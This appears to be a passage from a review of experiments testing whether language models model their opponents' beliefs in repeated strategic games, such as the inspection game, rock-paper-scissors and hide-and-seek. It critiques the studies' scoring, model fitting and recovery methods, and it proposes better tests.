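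The best response to 20 is 17, which earns 17 + 10 = 27. Levels 2 and 3 choose 14 and 11. Against 11, choosing 8 would earn 8 + 10 = 18, choosing 20 would earn 20 with no bonus, and choosing 18 would earn 18 + 3 = 21, so level 4 chooses 18.

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Request 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
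| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose; the higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the two demands total 20 or less; otherwise only the lower demand pays, at 80% | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | As described above | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could take a shortcut by repeatedly adding or subtracting the size of the first step. In Ring 11–20, this shortcut would lead from 11 to 8, 5 and 2, none of which is the right action at any level. Level 10 returns to 20, so Zhang and Sarkar left the tenth step of this game out of their results.

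### When the prompt describes the opponent's level

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model faced opponents from level 0 to level 9, so the right choice required between one and ten steps. In the first condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned.

Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%. If answers one level too high or too low also count as correct, every model scored above 80% in every game.

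To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the chain of actions each model wrote down before choosing. Sonnet's individual best responses were nearly always correct, but from the fifth level onwards it lost count and its chain was one step too short.

Sonnet's errors may come from the wording of the prompt rather than a limit on its depth of reasoning. The prompt described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary language, for example as somebody who assumes that you are a basic strategist. From level 4, where Sonnet's errors began, it named the level instead. A model that reads "Level 5" and plays the level-5 action, instead of the best response to it, will be exactly one step short. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

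The models' stated reasoning closely matched their choices. If a model wrote that it expected the level-5 action, it usually played the level-6 one. The comparison may overstate this agreement because it leaves out trials in which the action or the stated expectation didn't match a single level, and those trials are more likely to involve confused reasoning. The agreement also doesn't prove that the written reasoning determined the action.

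A correct action in this condition is good evidence that a model can use a description of what the opponent expects to make a forecast and best-respond to it. That meets the definition of belief attribution, and a model can't succeed in Ring 11–20 by repeating a fixed step. But the prompt gives the starting point and the number of steps, so the model could also treat the task as a calculation to repeat nine or ten times. The result doesn't show how many steps the model would take if it weren't told what kind of opponent it had.

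### When the model has only the opponent's past moves

In the second condition, the prompt did not describe the opponent, but the model could request 30 of the opponent's past moves. A program generated these moves with the logit rule, so an opponent above level 0 chose the best action for its level most often but sometimes chose others. A level-0 opponent chose at random. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models when the opponents were most consistent (λ = 10 on rescaled payoffs). Accuracy was lower with noisier opponents.

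| Game | Opponent's level described | 30 past moves only | Calculated score of a move counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% | 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | About 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer the opponent's level from its moves sharply reduces accuracy. The last column suggests another explanation. It shows how the move counter from the hide-and-seek example, which best-responds to the frequencies of past moves, would score under their method. The calculation assumes that the 30 moves match the program's odds exactly. The move counter uses the record well, yet it would also do well in the first game and fail almost completely in the last.

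This happens because only the best response to the opponent's ideal action is scored as correct, even though the opponent's actual play is noisy. In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent's ideal demand is 19, so the official answer is 18. But the opponent program demands 19 only about 41% of the time and 18 about 24% of the time, and nearly all its other demands are lower. A demand of 18 averages about 5.9 points because it almost always earns nothing unless the opponent demands 19. A demand of 15 averages about 10.5 points but is scored as an error.

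The all-pay auction has a milder version of the problem. Against most of the opponents, the most profitable bid is one higher than the official answer, because a small extra bid beats many of the opponent's deviations. The models' bids were within one level of the official answer in 78% to 90% of trials, and a move counter's bids would be that close in 90%.

The mismatch also affects the deepest level of the modified 11–20 game, where the official answer is 50. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. That choice pays 70 points for certain, while 50 would average only about 68, but Zhang and Sarkar describe it as falling back on the level-0 action.

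The low scores are therefore little evidence that the models couldn't model their opponents. Their results look more like those of players that forecast moves from past frequencies, but all four models did better in Ring 11–20 than such players would, perhaps because they sometimes replied to the most common past move instead of the whole record.

High scores in this condition don't show deep reasoning either, and are evidence of action forecasting at most. If an opponent has nearly always asked for 64 in the modified 11–20 game, a model needs only one step of reasoning to answer with 62, even though the scoring counts that as four. Distinguishability means that each depth of reasoning leads to a different action, but a player may find that action without reasoning to that depth.

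Zhang and Sarkar also looked for statements that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. Sonnet wrote such statements in 6% of trials and DeepSeek in 66%, and all four models were more accurate in the trials that contained them. This doesn't establish that attributing such reasoning to the opponent helped. Accuracy varied so much from game to game that writing these statements more often in the easier games could explain the difference.

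A better test would change the payoffs after the model has seen the record of the opponent's moves. Suppose the opponent has usually asked for 64, the level-3 action, and the organiser then tells both players that the 24-point bonus will go to whoever asks for exactly 3 less than the other, instead of 2 less. A level-3 opponent would now ask for 61, so a model that had inferred the opponent's level should ask for 58. A model that had only counted past moves would still expect 64 and ask for 61.

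## Fitting learning models to repeated play against known opponents

In a ring game, researchers draw conclusions from a few carefully arranged choices. In repeated play, they have less control over each choice but observe many more, so they can look for the learning rule that best fits a whole sequence of moves. They usually do this in five steps.

1. Write a program to play the opponent, so that they know how the opponent chooses and what would beat it.
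2. Let the tested model play many rounds against the program, and record every move.
3. Fit several learning rules to the record by adjusting their settings, such as the speed of learning.
4. Compare how well the fitted rules predict the moves, with a penalty for extra settings or a score on moves left out of the fitting.
5. Let the winning rule play against the same program on its own, and check whether its play resembles the tested model's.

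In step 4, a rule receives the true history before each prediction. In step 5, it continues from its own earlier choices, so small errors can build up. Step 4 always selects a rule, even if every rule on the list is wrong, and step 5 can reveal that they are.

### Influence play, term by term

*Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty, 2008) introduced influence play to explain how people play the inspection game. In this game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The employer prefers to inspect when the employee shirks and not to inspect when the employee works.

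Let p be the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect. Working is the best response if p is below one half, and shirking is the best response if p is above it. After each round, the influence player revises its estimate. In the version that Sohail and colleagues fitted to language models, the update is:

new p = p + η × (P − p) + κ × (Q − q)

P is 1 if the employer did not inspect in the round just played and 0 if it did, so P − p is the error in the employee's forecast. The learning rate η sets how far one error moves the forecast. Without the last term, the rule is fictitious play with more weight on recent rounds.

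The last term represents the second-order belief. Q is 1 if the employee just worked and 0 if it shirked, and q is the chance of working that the employer seems to have expected. Q − q is therefore the employer's surprise at the employee's last move, and κ sets how strongly the employee expects that surprise to affect the employer's next move. An employer who has seen more work than expected should be less inclined to inspect, so p goes up.

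The employee can't observe q, but it can infer q from p:

q = 1/5 − [1/(5β)] × ln[(1 − p)/p]

β measures how consistently a player chooses its better option. If p is one half, the logarithm is 0 and q is 1/5, which means that an employer that is equally likely to inspect or not expects work one time in five.

Suppose p is 0.5, η and κ are both 0.2, and the employee works in a round where the employer inspects. Then P = 0, Q = 1 and q = 0.2.

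Fictitious play: 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.40

Influence play: 0.40 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56

The fictitious player expects another inspection and works again. A reward learner also works again, because working was just rewarded. The influence player expects the employer to become less likely to inspect after seeing it work, so it shirks.

A player that always alternates between working and shirking would also shirk in this round. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) even treats alternation as a marker of theory of mind in this game. That may be reasonable for people. Hampton and colleagues found a brain region whose activity followed the difference between expected and actual influence, which gives the theory some support apart from the choices. The same inference is much riskier for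 a language model, which may simply have a habit of alternating.

### People and language models as employees

Sohail and colleagues ran language models 2,099 times in two games and compared them with 251 people. Of these, 399 runs and 67 people played the inspection game, each for 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was a program that itself used influence play, with some randomness and settings from earlier human data. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in August and September 2025. Each prompt listed the last ten rounds.

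The first three models played under two prompts. One asked only for a choice, and the other asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing, as Akata and colleagues had done with GPT-4. GPT-5 played under only the first prompt because it already reasons before answering.

| Employee | Average payoff per round | Rule that predicted its choices best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Influence play |
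| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None better than a fixed rate of working |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reward learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reward learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play |

For every model, predicting the employer's move before choosing raised the payoff by 7 to 9 points per round and changed the best-fitting rule to one that forecasts the employer. Without this step, GPT-5 was the only language model whose choices fitted influence play.

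For comparison, an employee who decides by tossing a coin earns an average of 25 points per round, whatever the employer does. The three models with the ordinary prompt earned much less, so the program was exploiting them. Asking for a prediction mostly stopped this. GPT-4.1's 27.8 points are only 11% above the coin-toss average, and GPT-5's 26.6 are 6% above it.

The models' predictions support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move more often than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. An employee who always best-responds to its prediction gets paid exactly when the prediction is right, which is consistent with GPT-4.1's payoff being above 25, DeepSeek's near 25 and Gemini's below 25. Gemini's choices fitted influence play, the most sophisticated rule on the list, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A good fit to that rule describes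 how a player's choices change from round to round, but doesn't show whether its beliefs about the opponent are accurate.

It is also unclear how much of the best-responding was the models' own. According to one of the paper's descriptions of the procedure, the prediction determined the choice. If so, the procedure guaranteed the link between prediction and choice that a test of other-modelling is supposed to detect.

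### A winning rule that works when DeepSeek shirks

Sohail and colleagues then let each winning rule play the game by itself, using the fitted settings.

| Employee | Worked | Winning rule worked | Switched | Winning rule switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 39.6% | 34.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
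| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23.4% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 46.6% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |

The reward learner that best predicted DeepSeek's choices worked in 66% of rounds when it played alone, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. DeepSeek almost always shirked, so a rule that uses this record to predict more shirking is nearly always right. When the rule plays for itself, it occasionally works, earns more points by doing so against an employer who keeps inspecting, and then works more and more often. It also earned about 27 points per round, roughly 50% more than DeepSeek.

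DeepSeek was therefore not learning from its rewards in the way described by the rule that won the comparison. A habit of repeating its last move is a better explanation. If DeepSeek had worked in a random 1.4% of rounds, it would have switched between working and shirking in nearly 3% of rounds, but it switched in only 0.4%. Such a habit wasn't among the candidate rules, so it couldn't have won the comparison.

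The simulated influence player worked about as often as GPT-5 and earned about as much, but it switched in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%. Choosing at random with GPT-5's rate of working would produce switches in 45% of rounds. GPT-5 therefore alternated more than chance and more than its best-fitting rule. The second-order term should produce extra alternation, but the simulation included that term and still switched less than GPT-5, so something else probably contributed, possibly a habit of alternating. For GPT-4.1 with predictions, influence play did reproduce the very high switching rate, but a bias towards alternation might do so as well.

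An experimenter could distinguish an influence player from one that alternates out of habit by telling the employee that the employer can't see its moves. An influence player would then have no reason to expect the employer to react, whereas a habitual one would keep alternating.

The fitted settings are hard to interpret for language models. Human players with a higher κ switched more often and earned more, and those with a higher η followed the employer's last move more closely, as the theory predicts. This check depends on differences between players, but runs of one language model with the same prompt were nearly identical. Fifty runs of DeepSeek are therefore closer to one player measured fifty times than to fifty players. Sohail and colleagues conclude that only the human settings are interpretable, so GPT-5's κ is not a usable measure of how much second-order reasoning it did.

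### Rules that infer the opponent's level

Influence play assumes a particular kind of opponent from the start. Other rules estimate how deeply the opponent reasons during the match. One is k-ToM, which Devaine and colleagues used in their hide-and-seek study. Another is CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), developed for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026).

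CHASE uses the steps of a level-k model, starting from a level-0 player that tends to repeat its most frequent recent move. Suppose both players have recently favoured rock. A level-0 opponent will probably play rock again. A level-1 opponent expects the other player to play rock, so it plays paper. A level-2 opponent expects the other player to reason this way and play paper, so it plays scissors.

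If the opponent now plays scissors, that is evidence for level 2. CHASE updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old belief in each level by the probability that this level gave to the move:

new belief in level k = [old belief in k × chance of the move at k] / [the same product, summed over all levels]

Suppose the three levels start out equally likely, and each makes its preferred move with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. After the scissors, the belief in level 2 rises from 0.33 to 0.2/(0.067 + 0.067 + 0.2) = 0.6. A second move that only level 2 prefers raises it to 0.82. The player then predicts the opponent's next move by weighting each level's move probabilities by these beliefs, and best-responds to that prediction with some noise. The player considers only levels below its own maximum, so it can't recognise opponents at or above that level.

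A rival rule called ToMk, which Harmen de Weerd and others published in 2018, replaces Bayes' rule with a running confidence score. (Despite the name, it is not the same as k-ToM.) For a player that considers one step of reasoning beyond its basic strategy, the score c changes after each round like this:

new c = (1 − α) × c + α × I

I is 1 if the extra step predicted the opponent's move and 0 if it didn't, and α is a learning rate. The higher the confidence, the more the player relies on the extra step instead of the basic strategy. The basic strategy already best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, which CHASE counts as level 1, so levels in the two rules aren't interchangeable.

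Buergi and colleagues fitted CHASE, ToMk and several simpler rules to the play of 553 people in nine versions of the game, and CHASE performed best overall. According to the fitted rule, about 78% of the people who faced programmed opponents of levels 0, 1 and 2 correctly inferred the levels.

### GPT-5 against three levels of opponent

Sohail and colleagues used the same design for the second part of their study, in September and October 2025. DeepSeek and GPT-5 played 40 rounds per run against a program fixed at level 0, 1 or 2, and DeepSeek also played with the prompt that asked for a prediction. There were 1,700 runs, and 184 people played all three opponents. A win was worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

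GPT-5 scored highest against every opponent. It was also the only player that did better as the opponents reasoned more deeply, gaining about 0.06 points per round for each extra level of reasoning. People lost 0.03 points per level, DeepSeek lost 0.23, and DeepSeek with predictions lost 0.12.

ToMk best explained GPT-5's choices, and CHASE best explained those of people and of DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt. When DeepSeek had to predict first, its choices were best explained by fictitious play, which doesn't infer the opponent's level. DeepSeek's average score didn't change significantly. The prediction step moved DeepSeek towards a simpler rule here, whereas it moved models towards more sophisticated rules in the inspection game.

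To see how GPT-5 adapted, the researchers used CHASE to estimate the level of its play in each round. Against opponents of levels 0, 1 and 2, it most often played at levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, one level above its opponent. People clearly did the same against level 0, but only partly against level 1 and not against level 2.

Several qualifications limit how far these estimates support belief attribution. The researchers excluded nearly half of the rounds because the fitted rule had no dominant belief in them. CHASE, the rule they used to interpret GPT-5's play, fitted its choices as closely as ToMk did but lost to ToMk because it was more complex. The share of rounds at the right level also did not significantly predict players' scores in any group. If GPT-5 succeeded by inferring the level, one would expect some connection, although nearly identical runs would make one hard to detect.

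The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. Sohail and colleagues gave the people they recruited online three seconds per choice and no list of earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had the last ten rounds in its prompt and as long as it needed. Most of Buergi and colleagues' participants, who played in a laboratory in Zurich for money that depended on their scores, adapted to all three levels.

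Another, simpler way to beat the level-2 program is to learn the order of its moves. Suppose the program considers only the last round. After playing rock, it expects paper and plays scissors. After scissors, it expects rock and plays paper, and after paper, it expects scissors and plays rock. It therefore repeats rock, scissors, paper whatever the other player does. A player that notices this order can predict every move without reasoning about beliefs. The real program had a longer memory and some noise, so its moves would have been less regular, but a list of ten recent rounds could still help a player spot such a pattern. Using such patterns might explain why GPT-5 did better against deeper opponents, which is odd if each extra level demands an extra step of reasoning. None of the six candidate rules tracked the order of the opponent's moves.

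### Letting a search write the rules

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to avoid relying on an incomplete list of published rules. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. The programs had to predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors, and they scored better for accurate predictions on games left out of the fitting and for simple code.

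The data came from 300-round games against 15 programmed opponents, or bots. Seven bots follow a fixed rule, such as cycling through the three moves or copying the other player's last move, nine times out of ten. The other eight are adaptive bots, which look for patterns in the other player's moves and play whatever beats the move they predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every bot in November and December 2025, which gave 90,000 choices per model. An earlier experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul supplied 129,087 choices by 411 people against the same bots.

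The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the fixed bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on. Against the hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have, and the other three models won only slightly more often than it would have.

For each player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. All five programs combine two parts. One is a table of values that the program learns from payoffs, and the other is a record of the opponent's moves. The record differs in size:

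| Player | What the program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move (3 numbers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each other move (9 numbers) |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves (27 numbers) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents than people do. But the researchers place all five players at level 1, because none of the programs represents what the opponent expects.

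The programs are good predictors. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives that model's moves a typical probability of 0.49, against 0.33 for a random guess. But prediction doesn't establish that the models were forecasting. The Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs also update the values of moves the player didn't make, according to what those moves would have earned. This is what the scorekeeper does in hide-and-seek, and its averages always match the move counter's expected payoffs. The same proof works if both keep separate figures for each of the opponent's previous moves. A large enough table of payoffs could therefore replace the record of the opponent's moves without changing a single choice. (The fictitious play that fitted DeepSeek in the inspection game has the same weakness.)

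Wang and colleagues tested one program after multiplying all the payoffs by ten, and it still predicted fairly well. This test can't separate the two explanations, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change any best response. Raising the payoff just for wins with paper could separate them, if the researchers looked only at the next choice.

Even the description of the program for people is doubtful. The published code seems to use the opponent's move frequencies to look up values learned from past payoffs, and it contains no table of the game's payoffs for calculating a best response. The programs for Gemini and GPT 5.1 do contain an explicit forecast and a response to it.

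The simulation check was also easier to pass than Sohail and colleagues' version. Wang and colleagues replayed real games and had the program generate one move at a time, always from the true history. The resulting win rates were close to the real ones, but errors can't build up in this kind of replay, so the reward learner that failed so badly for DeepSeek might well have passed.

### Second-order beliefs or a longer memory?

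The two studies seem to disagree. GPT-5's choices fitted rules with second-order beliefs in Sohail and colleagues' experiments, but the slightly newer GPT 5.1 came out at level 1 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though it was prompted to consider the opponent's strategy.

Both studies used rock-paper-scissors, so the choice of game can't be the whole explanation. The opponents may matter more. Wang and colleagues' fixed bots have no expectations, so second-order reasoning gives no advantage against them. Their adaptive bots do predict the other player's moves, and a player that anticipated those predictions could beat them, but the stronger language models hardly did. GPT 5.1 may have been unable to reason about such complicated predictions. Or it may have reasoned about them against only one or two of the bots, which a single program fitted to its play against all 15 would easily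 miss.

The disagreement probably comes mostly from the candidate rules. In the inspection game, influence play is the only rule on Sohail and colleagues' list in which the player's own last move directly changes its forecast of the opponent. An effect of that move can therefore count as evidence for second-order beliefs even when it has another cause, such as a habit of alternating. Most of Wang and colleagues' programs keep separate values for each combination of both players' previous moves, so they can account for the same effect without beliefs. Their search also favoured simple code, which made programs with recursive reasoning less likely to be selected.

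Wang and colleagues extended a published learning model to include reasoning about the opponent's reasoning, but their programs still predicted better for every player. This is some evidence against second-order beliefs, but the extended model differed from the programs in many other ways.

A fairer comparison would fit both sets of rules to both sets of games and then let the best-fitting rules play freely. If a program that records which move follows which reproduced GPT-5's play against the level-2 opponent, we would not need to credit GPT-5 with a belief about what that opponent expected. If the program failed where CHASE or ToMk succeeded, the case for crediting GPT-5 with such a belief would be much stronger than it is now.

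### Can the method find the right rule?

Researchers use model recovery to check the fitting method before relying on its results. They generate artificial games with each candidate rule, fit all the candidates to every game, and count how often the rule that generated a game fits it best. If fictitious play often fits best on games generated by influence play, then finding that it fits the real data best is weak evidence that the language model follows that rule.

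The economist Timothy Salmon made this point about learning rules in 2001. He simulated players whose rules he knew and applied the statistical methods economists then used. These methods often had trouble identifying the right rule.

Buergi and colleagues ran a recovery test and could reliably distinguish CHASE from its rivals. The main confusions were between reward learning and versions of Camerer and Ho's model, which gives some credit to actions the player didn't take. But the result applies to games like the ones they simulated, with settings estimated from people who had played 240 rounds each. Sohail and colleagues combined three 40-round runs into each artificial "participant", so each had only 120 rounds, and the settings were quite different. They report that they could recover the settings of each winning rule in rock-paper-scissors. This shows that one can measure the learning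 rate of a player known to use CHASE, but it would take a separate test to show that one can tell whether a player uses CHASE.

Some records of play make it impossible to recover the rule that produced them. If an employee shirks in all 150 rounds, its choices fit a fixed habit, a slow reward learner or a fictitious player who is sure that nobody will inspect. Only the employer's behaviour makes some of these explanations less plausible. Recovery tests also can't detect a rule that isn't among the candidates, such as DeepSeek's apparent habit of repeating itself.

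### How many rounds it takes

Suppose the true rule correctly gives an employee a 0.7 chance of working in a certain kind of round, while its rival gives 0.5. The average evidence in favour of the true rule from one such round is:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.082

Each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Moving from even odds to odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or about 36 rounds at 0.082 nats per round.

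The average evidence is sufficient after 36 rounds, but results vary by chance, so the true rule has slightly less than an even chance of having reached 20 to 1 by then. The experimenter needs about 95 rounds to raise that chance to 90%.

Only rounds in which the two rules disagree are informative. If they disagree in one round out of five, getting 36 informative rounds takes a match of 180 rounds, which is longer than the inspection game, and getting 95 takes 475. Smaller disagreements require many more rounds. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.5, each round yields only 0.005 nats, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 600 rounds.

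Real differences can be this small. Influence play predicted the choices of Sohail and colleagues' human employees better than a fixed rate of working by 60 nats in total, or 0.006 nats per choice over some 10,000 choices. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 500 choices by one person, and each person made 150. GPT-5's play was more regular, and the advantage was 0.077 nats per choice, so about 39 choices would be enough. Both figures are relative to a player that learns nothing, so they don't measure how much the second-order term added to fictitious play.

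Hsieh and colleagues fitted these rules to the choices and response times of 122 people, some of them with brain damage, who had each played 150 rounds of the inspection game. On a standard score that penalises extra settings, influence play beat reward learning by an average of 1.1 points per person and fictitious play by 2.1, which amounts to odds of less than 2 to 1 and less than 3 to 1. Added up over all 122 people, the evidence is much stronger, but only if we assume that everybody used the same rule, and fictitious play fitted one group of patients slightly better.

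It is easy to collect more rounds with language models, but choosing a better opponent may help more than adding rounds. Before testing a model, the experimenter can simulate the rival rules against several programmed employers and choose the employer that most often leads the rules to different actions. An employer that always inspects would not separate reward learning from fictitious play well, because both rules would soon settle on working and almost none of the later rounds would be informative. It could still help identify influence play, since an influence player with the settings in the earlier example would continue to shirk occasionally.

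## Inferring the other player versus using information about them

A player that models its opponent has to forecast the opponent's next move from past rounds, work out the best response, and then play it. Each step can fail while the others work. In hide-and-seek, a seeker may misread the past rounds and expect the hider in the wrong place. It may forecast correctly but work out the wrong response, such as going where the hider won't be. Or it may work out the right response but still choose whichever place the prompt lists first.

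A language model's final score doesn't show whether it failed to infer what the other player would do or failed to use that information. Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal from functional theory of mind, which separates the model's forecast of the other player from its score. Learning models fitted to its choices only estimate what that forecast might have been. To measure each step, an experimenter needs an opponent whose expectations are known.

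### Opponents with known beliefs

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues reported tests of this kind using repeated hide-and-seek. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew before every round how likely the opponent was to choose each place. Some opponents also estimated how likely the tested model was to choose each place, and the researchers knew those estimates too.

Three of the programs were simple: one chose at random with a fixed bias, one learned from rewards and one played win-stay/lose-switch. The other three, ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, used beliefs about the tested model. ToM0 learned how often the tested model chose each place, while ToM1 and ToM2 treated it as a learner too.

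The study used three kinds of test. In live play, a model played each opponent in 20 matches of 50 rounds. In fixed-history tests, the model received part of a recorded match and predicted the next move, so its own choices couldn't affect its later inputs. In supplied-information tests, the prompt also included normally hidden information, such as the opponent's belief.

Forecasts and belief reports were scored by mean squared error. If the true probability is 0.6 and the model's estimate is 0.8, the squared error is 0.04. A useful baseline is the error of a player that always answers 0.5.

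Live scores run from −50 to 50 and are easy to misread. Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 in all 20 matches of one test against win-stay/lose-switch. A seeker that alternates between the tree and the wall would do as well. If it finds the hider, both switch places. If it misses, the hider stays put and the seeker moves to the hider's place. The seeker therefore wins every round after the first, and scores 48 if it loses the first. Alternating works as well for a hider.

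### Higher scores without accurate beliefs

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best reply in recorded games. When it played seeker against ToM2, its average score was −13.5 before this training and 2.3 afterwards. As hider, it improved from −14.4 to −1.2. But both new scores are close to 0, the average for tossing a coin, so the model may have only become harder to predict. Against GPT-5.4, which it hadn't met in training, it scored 1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

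In a second version of the training, the model also wrote down the opponent's strategy and next move, and the best reply. Its scores against ToM2 improved in both roles, but on six fixed histories its reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than always answering 0.5, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.011. The error in its move forecasts fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still far higher than the 0.052 from always answering 0.5. This is only modest evidence that the model hadn't learned to track beliefs, because there were so few histories and the questions differed from those in live play.

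Other versions of the same model failed at different steps. Before training, the model playing as seeker chose a reply that fitted its own prediction of the hider's move in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, compared with 959 as hider. It seems to have often avoided the place it predicted, which is right only for a hider. After a later round of training by trial and error, its prediction, reply and final move agreed more than 99% of the time, but its predictions were still less accurate than a constant prediction of 0.5, with an error of 0.117 against 0.078.

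### Withholding the opponent's description

Training directly on the opponent's move probabilities helped much more. With a description of the opponent in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 from a constant forecast. On new matches, removing the description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052, so a typical forecast was off by about 23 percentage points instead of about 11.

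The model apparently couldn't work out from the record what kind of opponent it faced, so it needed to be told. However, it had always seen a description of the opponent in training, so a prompt without one was also unfamiliar. To check this, the researchers continued the training in two ways, leaving out the description in half of the examples or in none. On new matches without the description, the error was 0.034 for the model trained with half of the descriptions left out and 0.049 for the model trained with all of them.

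Unfamiliarity therefore explains part of the problem, but the model trained on mixed examples still did much better with the description, at 0.009. Its forecasts of ToM0 also got worse, and against ToM2 it wasn't clearly better than a constant guess. The description combined the opponent's type, settings and starting values, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

### True beliefs and shuffled beliefs

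Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on fixed histories to see whether a stronger model had the same difficulty. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic.

When the model was not given the rules or the opponent's identity, its belief reports over 24 matches had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. Its move forecasts had an error of 0.059. A predictor trained for this task reached an error of 0.019 using the same records. This suggests the records contained usable information, although training gave the predictor an advantage.

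A report can be less accurate than a constant guess and still be informative. Suppose the hider thinks there is a 0.55 chance that the seeker will go to the tree, and the model reports 0.8. The model's squared error is 0.0625, compared with 0.0025 for a constant guess of 0.5. But only the model's report correctly indicates that the hider thinks the seeker is more likely than not to go to the tree.

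In the main intervention, the researchers took 54 decisions from six matches and replaced only GPT-5.4's own belief report with the opponent's true belief. The model then chose the best action in 52 cases (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%), and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. GPT-5.4 could evidently use the opponent's belief when given it, even though it had failed to infer it.

Any number in that part of the prompt might have helped, perhaps by reminding the model to consider its opponent. The researchers therefore also supplied shuffled beliefs, which were true beliefs taken from other matches, so they had the same form but usually the wrong content. Compared with shuffled beliefs, true beliefs reduced the average loss from not choosing the best action by 0.296 points per decision (95% confidence interval 0.197 to 0.391), so the content mattered.

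The loss was also 0.187 points lower with true beliefs than with the model's own reports. By subtraction, the loss was about 0.11 points lower with the model's own reports than with shuffled beliefs, so the reports probably carried some information.

The test requires little reasoning once a player is told what the opponent believes, because the player only needs to do the opposite of what the opponent expects. If the hider expects the seeker at the tree, the hider will choose the wall, and the seeker should go there. If the seeker expects the hider at the tree, the seeker will look there, and the hider should choose the wall. A player that follows this rule still uses the opponent's belief to choose an action, but this doesn't show that it could infer the belief or that it understands how the opponent formed it.

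In a separate test of a trained Qwen2.5-7B, replacing true numerical beliefs with shuffled ones changed 62 of the model's 600 final choices, but it chose the best action equally often in both conditions. A change in behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that a model benefits from correct information about the other player.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these results all come from one game with two actions, in which different beliefs can lead to the same choice. The 54 decisions in the main intervention came from only six matches, so they are not independent tests. Because the histories were fixed, the model's choices could not affect its opponent. Each training result comes from a single run.

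### Changing the description or the payoffs

An experimenter can also keep the record the same and change the description of the opponent. In the ten-round example, the seeker chose the tree seven times and the hider chose it six times. If the experimenter tells the player the hider draws its place from a bag with a fixed mix of tickets, the best forecast is the tree. If the experimenter says the hider avoids the seeker's favourite place, it is the wall. A player that uses only the record will make the same choice both times. Zhang and Sarkar gave their models either a description of the opponent or 30 of its past moves, but not both, so their experiment doesn't include this comparison.

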